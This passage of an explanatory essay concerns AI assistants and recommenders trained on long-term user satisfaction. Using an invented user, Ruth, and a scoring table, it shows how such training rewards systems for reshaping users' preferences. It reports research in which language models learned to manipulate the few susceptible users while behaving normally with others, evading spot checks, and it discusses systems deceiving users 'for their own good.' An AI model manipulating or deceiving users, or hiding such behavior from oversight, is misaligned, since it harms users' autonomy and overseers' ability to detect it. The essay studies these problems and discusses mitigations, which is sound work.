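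To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to track what Ruth wanted over several years and what the assistant said to her during that time. The privacy objection is stronger here than for an ordinary follow-up survey, because a record of which arguments have changed someone's mind could also be used to change it again. The Knight-Georgetown Institute mentions an approach that would collect less data, in which a small group of users deliberates at length about what serves them and the platform applies the results to everyone. A company could learn from this what kinds of influence people reject, but not whether the assistant had used them on Ruth.

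Money also affects which aims companies set. Moehring and colleagues point out that advertising pays for clicks this quarter and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They propose requiring platforms to disclose how those teams are judged. A company that sells an assistant by subscription has somewhat better incentives, and OpenAI argues that its goals and its users' goals are aligned because people pay for what helps them. That is true for many tasks, but a company can earn more from a user who keeps needing help than from one who learns to do without it. At $20 a month, a language learner who becomes fluent in two years and cancels has paid $480, while one who relies on live translation for five years has paid $1,200.

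The loss may be smaller than companies fear. Participants in Khambatta's experiment were willing to pay more for the feed that got fewer clicks. Kazeev and Phan note that AI companies already treat sycophancy as a defect and spend money on reducing it, even though users reward it in the moment. Ranking by engagement does help retention, though, and the researcher Jonathan Stray says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that it often makes a better product too. A company that gives it up entirely could lose users who were getting something worthwhile. The evidence so far suggests that moderate changes can pay for themselves, but it gives no reason to expect a company to profit from users who finish learning and leave.

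### When changing the user pays

Even a company with good intentions and no financial pressure would face the problem of manipulation. A system rewarded for how satisfied someone is later can raise its reward by improving the person's life or by changing the person to be easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard training assumes that a user's preferences stay fixed. Their model treats preferences as something the system's own actions can change:

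total reward = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃) + …

Here aₜ is what the system does at time t, θₜ is the user's preferences at that time, and R is how well the action satisfies them. The user's later preferences, θₜ₊₁, depend partly on aₜ. Training favors the sequence of actions with the largest total R, including actions that raise the total only by changing the user's preferences.

In an invented example, Ruth would rate a month of her usual evenings at 5. If her feed filled those evenings with gossip clips, she would rate the first month at 3, but her tastes would change by the end of it and she would rate each later month at 8. If the feed showed her slow Finnish films instead, she would acquire a taste for them over the first month and give the same ratings.

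| How the company scores the year | Usual evenings | Gossip clips | Finnish films |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Each month by her tastes at the time | 60 | 91 | 91 |
| All twelve months by her tastes at the start | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| All twelve months by the tastes she ends up with | 60 | 96 | 96 |

A feed optimized over one month scores best by leaving Ruth's evenings as they are, but over two months it scores 11 points by changing her and 10 by not. The same arithmetic made a hard year of practice worthwhile once the company counted enough years. A horizon long enough to capture the value of learning Finnish is therefore also long enough to reward the feed for turning Ruth into someone who prefers gossip.

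The last two columns are identical, so none of these scoring rules can allow the films and forbid the clips. Judging by her original tastes forbids both, and would forbid most of what people mean by education. Judging by her later tastes allows both, and so does asking her at the end whether she is glad, because by then she would approve of either.

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion by comparing eight definitions of what a system should optimize when preferences can change. Each definition either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it can do little for them. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often real products behave this way, but it does show that better data won't solve the problem.

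A system can change people's beliefs as well as their tastes. Kazeev and Phan observe that flattering illusions about themselves help keep people motivated. Training a system on outcomes would reward it for exaggerated encouragement that gets someone to train for a marathon, or for leaving out facts so that someone drops a bad business plan. The system would "learn to deceive users for their own good." They describe sycophancy and paternalism as mirror images, since one deceives to win approval and the other to improve results. If Ruth's assistant falsely told her that most learners are fluent in eighteen months, she might practice harder and score better on tests, which would reward the assistant for lying.

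### Limits on influence

The simplest safeguard is to shorten the horizon. A system that isn't rewarded for next year's results has no incentive to spend this month reshaping someone. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps only partly. The system can still change people without being rewarded for the change. If Ruth had rated the clips at 6 from the start, a feed optimizing one month ahead would have shown them, and her tastes would have shifted anyway.

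It also doesn't prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average score or a spot check on typical users would have missed the manipulation. Using another model to filter out bad replies during training worked in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

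A second approach is to predict the change in users' preferences and penalize it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used records of past behavior to train a model that could estimate, before launch, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. The designer defines a set of "safe shifts," such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender, and penalizes the recommender for going beyond them. In simulations, recommenders trained only for long-run engagement shifted users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided this and still produced engagement.

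In Ruth's case, a simple version of the penalty would subtract points for every month in which her tastes differed from what they would otherwise have been. The clips lead by 31 points and change her tastes for eleven months, so any penalty above about 2.8 points a month would stop the feed from changing her tastes. The same penalty also rules out the films. The company would need to add an exception for changes she asked for, and to record her request before the feed could influence it. It would also need a good estimate of how her tastes would have developed without the feed, which is hard to get for someone who has used one every day for ten years.

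Kazeev and Phan add that honesty should be a fixed constraint rather than another term in the reward. If honesty only added points to the reward, a large enough improvement in Ruth's Finnish would justify a lie. The constraint lets the assistant choose its emphasis and timing, as a tactful doctor does, but not invent the eighteen months.

A company can also train the assistant only on short-term behavior that people can inspect, such as asking for Ruth's own draft before commenting, and leave long-term results to its staff. They would use three-year results to decide whether to keep that behavior. The assistant then has much less room to find its own way to those results. Some of the incentive to steer people remains, because a company that picks the best of a hundred versions by their long-run scores may pick one that scores well by changing people.

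The choice of outcome measure affects how serious this is. The assistant can raise a satisfaction rating by lowering Ruth's standards, or a goal score by persuading her to aim for two minutes of conversation. An examiner's test of her Finnish, however, does not depend on what she has come to want. For her friendship, the closest equivalent to that test is the friend's account, which the assistant has had no chance to influence unless the friend uses the same assistant.
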